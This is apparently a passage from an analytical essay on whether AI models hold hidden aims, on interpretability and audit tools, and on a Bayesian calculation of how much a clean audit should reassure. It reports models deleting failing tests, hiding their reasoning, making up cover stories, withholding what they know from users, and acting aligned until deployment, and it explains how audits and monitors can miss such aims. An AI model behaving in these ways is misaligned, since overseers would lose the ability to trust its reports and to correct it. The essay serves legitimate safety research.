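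One easy version is oversight, because people can still read a transcript, judge whether the model did something wrong, and train the fault away. They can't do this once a model's work is too complex for them to follow. The other is misaligned characters, which were easy to catch as of late 2025 because they wrote their bad reasons in the chain of thought and misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. The 2026 evidence already weakens this second point. The early Mythos Preview wrote nothing about a grader before it set its misleading variable, and nothing about being caught when it deleted a failing test.

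Hubinger expects misaligned characters to hide better as networks improve. Suppose a network can play either an AI from fiction or its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. Either character can be aligned or misaligned. A weak network plays the superintelligence badly, so that character earns little reward and training does not select it. As the network gets better at prediction, it plays the superintelligence competently, and that character starts to earn more reward than the fictional AI. Training then selects characters of that kind, and the misaligned ones would be much harder to detect than a chatbot that blackmails an engineer the way an AI in a film might.

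The argument is speculative and none of the ten cases tests it, but it does expose a weak point in the persona selection hypothesis. Marks, Lindsey and Olah expect that dangerous traits can still be found because they would resemble human ones. The toxic persona feature fits that expectation, since it responds to war memoirs and villains. But a character built from the model's guesses about superintelligence might have no counterpart in human writing.

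Hubinger worries most about long-horizon reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks such as running a business for months. This training rewards gathering resources and influence. An agent with long-term goals then has a reason to act aligned until deployment, and once it does so convincingly, training no longer corrects its goals. At the start of 2024, he estimated a 20–25% chance that this route would be catastrophic, compared with 10–15% for misaligned characters and 5–10% for pretraining by itself. He has since lowered the pretraining estimate to 1–5%, because larger pretrained models have remained predictors rather than becoming agents. He considers the good behavior of current assistants weak evidence about the long-horizon route, because he thinks developers had done little training of that kind.

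Pessimists can draw on the internal evidence too:

- Knowledge and words come apart. Qwen3 models seem to know more about Tiananmen than they say, and Opus 4.5 recognized search results as fake without telling the user.
- Suspicion of a test can be silent, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than the transcript suggests.
- Unwanted characters persist after alignment training. Nadaf steered an ordinary Qwen model into misbehavior that it never showed unprompted.
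- Tools miss states that are inactive. FAR.AI's probe caught the denials about Bird Labs for enterprise customers but not for free ones.

The last point matters most for hidden aims, because it gives a specific way that a search could find nothing even when a hidden aim exists. The persistence of characters matters least, because a model that stores a representation of a villain may only know what such a character is like. The best evidence from model internals for Redwood Research's doubts about present models comes from Mythos Preview's rare cover-ups.

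Optimists and pessimists disagree most sharply about how far evidence from current models extrapolates to stronger ones. Garriga-Alonso answers the objection that models are still too weak to take over by arguing that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their chain of thought, and that no such plot has appeared. This argument assumes that models do their important thinking in writing. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The absence of written plots, which was reasonable evidence about the models of 2025, is therefore weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

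Others at Anthropic place the difficulty in the future as well. Jan Leike told Transformer that researchers are "still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because models aren't really superhuman yet. *Alignment is not solved* says that people may eventually stop understanding a model's outputs, and that improving it would then be like trying to raise a score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust. It adds that Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks with no clear right answer, despite aiming much of its 2025 oversight research at them. The post's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the tasks for which Anthropic has labels, so those tasks may be a poor testing ground.

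More alarming claims come from inside the companies, but these are harder to weigh. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) relays an Axios report based on at least 24 sources. Some of them describe models that reach conclusions without showing their work, hide their reasoning and make up cover stories. This description is credible because the published Mythos episodes include all of these behaviors. But Novara's account gives no rates or transcripts, so it can't show whether the newest models do these things more often.

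### What interpretability teams now expect from their tools

Optimism about models is separate from optimism about interpretability tools. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is skeptical of the tools. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways to judge whether a superintelligent system is safe, through interpretability or anything else. He wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defense, alongside methods such as scenarios that tempt a model to reveal its intent, and fine-tuning that makes it more forthcoming or plants a false belief to trick it.

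In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda objects that people who notice that behavioral tests can be fooled often turn to interpretability without asking whether it is any more reliable. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a method he called boring but effective. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that nothing else will either.

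By December 2025, his team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a network's full mechanism, and toward problems on which researchers can measure progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces this change and recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and building new ones only when those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* supports this approach with the example of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

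Anthropic's team followed a year later. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how those parts produce behavior. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The two practical aims are to monitor misalignment that models don't put into words and to trace unwanted behavior to its cause.

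Part of the reason is that newer models are harder to monitor. Lindsey also points to real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the context drove its decision. Karvonen and colleagues found that current tools did not help identify those parts of the context for simple behaviors, so the new program is taking on an unsolved problem.

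The shift is a setback for anyone who hoped to confirm alignment. A complete account of a network's mechanism could in principle rule out an inactive aim, because it would cover the weights that would produce such an aim. Monitoring can detect an aim only when something activates it. Anthropic still does some research on cognition and on how training generalizes, which may eventually narrow that gap, but a full account is no longer the team's main goal.

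Some outsiders have become more hopeful about fully understanding models. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main function, whereas earlier work had found neurons that respond to unrelated things. If he is right, auditors could interpret a model's neurons directly and would depend less on whether an autoencoder had learned the right feature. That would help, because different teams who mapped features in the same model got different results, as *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports.

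Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the work in *I Can See Everything*, calls it important and partly oversold. The headline improvement, from 1.7% interpretable neurons to 90%, doesn't compare like with like, and he doesn't think the result means interpretability will soon be solved. An auditor who knows that a neuron stands for secrecy would also still have the hardest step left, which is finding out whether the model is keeping a secret or reading about one.

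Hubinger gives the best reason to keep improving the tools. A more capable model can get better at acting aligned in tests, but he sees no clear reason why it should get better at not thinking about the act. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on Opus 4.6 supports his argument, since they could decode the model's suspicion when it didn't voice it. The main doubt comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who warn that a well-practiced habit may run outside the part of the network that their lens can read.

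### How far a clean audit should move anyone

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden aim, and an audit wrongly raises an alarm on 10% of models that have none. The audit finds nothing. With p as the starting chance, r as the share of hidden aims that the audit catches and f as the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance:

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

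In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden aim, and the audit passes 810 of the 900 honest ones. If the audit catches 75% of the hidden aims, it also passes 25 models that have one, so about 3% of the models that pass (25 / 835) have a hidden aim. If it catches 20%, it passes 80 such models, and the share is about 9% (80 / 890).

The table repeats the calculation for a reader who starts out more trusting and one who starts out more worried.

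| Starting chance of a hidden aim | After a clean audit that catches 75% | After a clean audit that catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 40% | 15.6% | 37.2% |

The weaker audit leaves the two readers almost as far apart as they began. The better audit changes both readers' estimates a lot, though they still disagree. An alarm from the better audit would raise a 10% chance to 45%, while an alarm from the weaker one would raise it to only 18%. If the detection rate were 10%, the same as the false-alarm rate, neither a clean result nor an alarm would change either reader's estimate.

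All of these inputs are illustrative, and the real values are unknown. Nobody knows how often ordinary training produces a hidden aim, so the starting chance has not been measured. The published probabilities can't be used as the starting chance, because Hubinger's figures concern catastrophe from future training and Dalrymple's figure concerns existential risk from AI as a whole.

The detection rate is known only for aims that researchers planted. AuditBench's hardest and easiest models gave rates close to the two used here, so both are realistic for some kind of target. We can only guess where in that range natural aims would fall, or whether they would fall below it.

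Researchers have hardly studied how often auditors flag harmless models (the false-alarm rate). Treutlein and colleagues' auditors cleared both harmless models they examined, but with only two models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 78% at the 95% confidence level.

Nanda's case for several layers of defense also depends on whether the layers fail independently, which is unknown. If five independent audits each catch 20% of hidden aims and all come back clean, the 10% chance falls to 5.8%. But if the aim is active only for enterprise customers and every auditor poses as a free one, all five audits miss it for the same reason. The last four then add no evidence, and the chance stays at 9%, where it was after the first audit.
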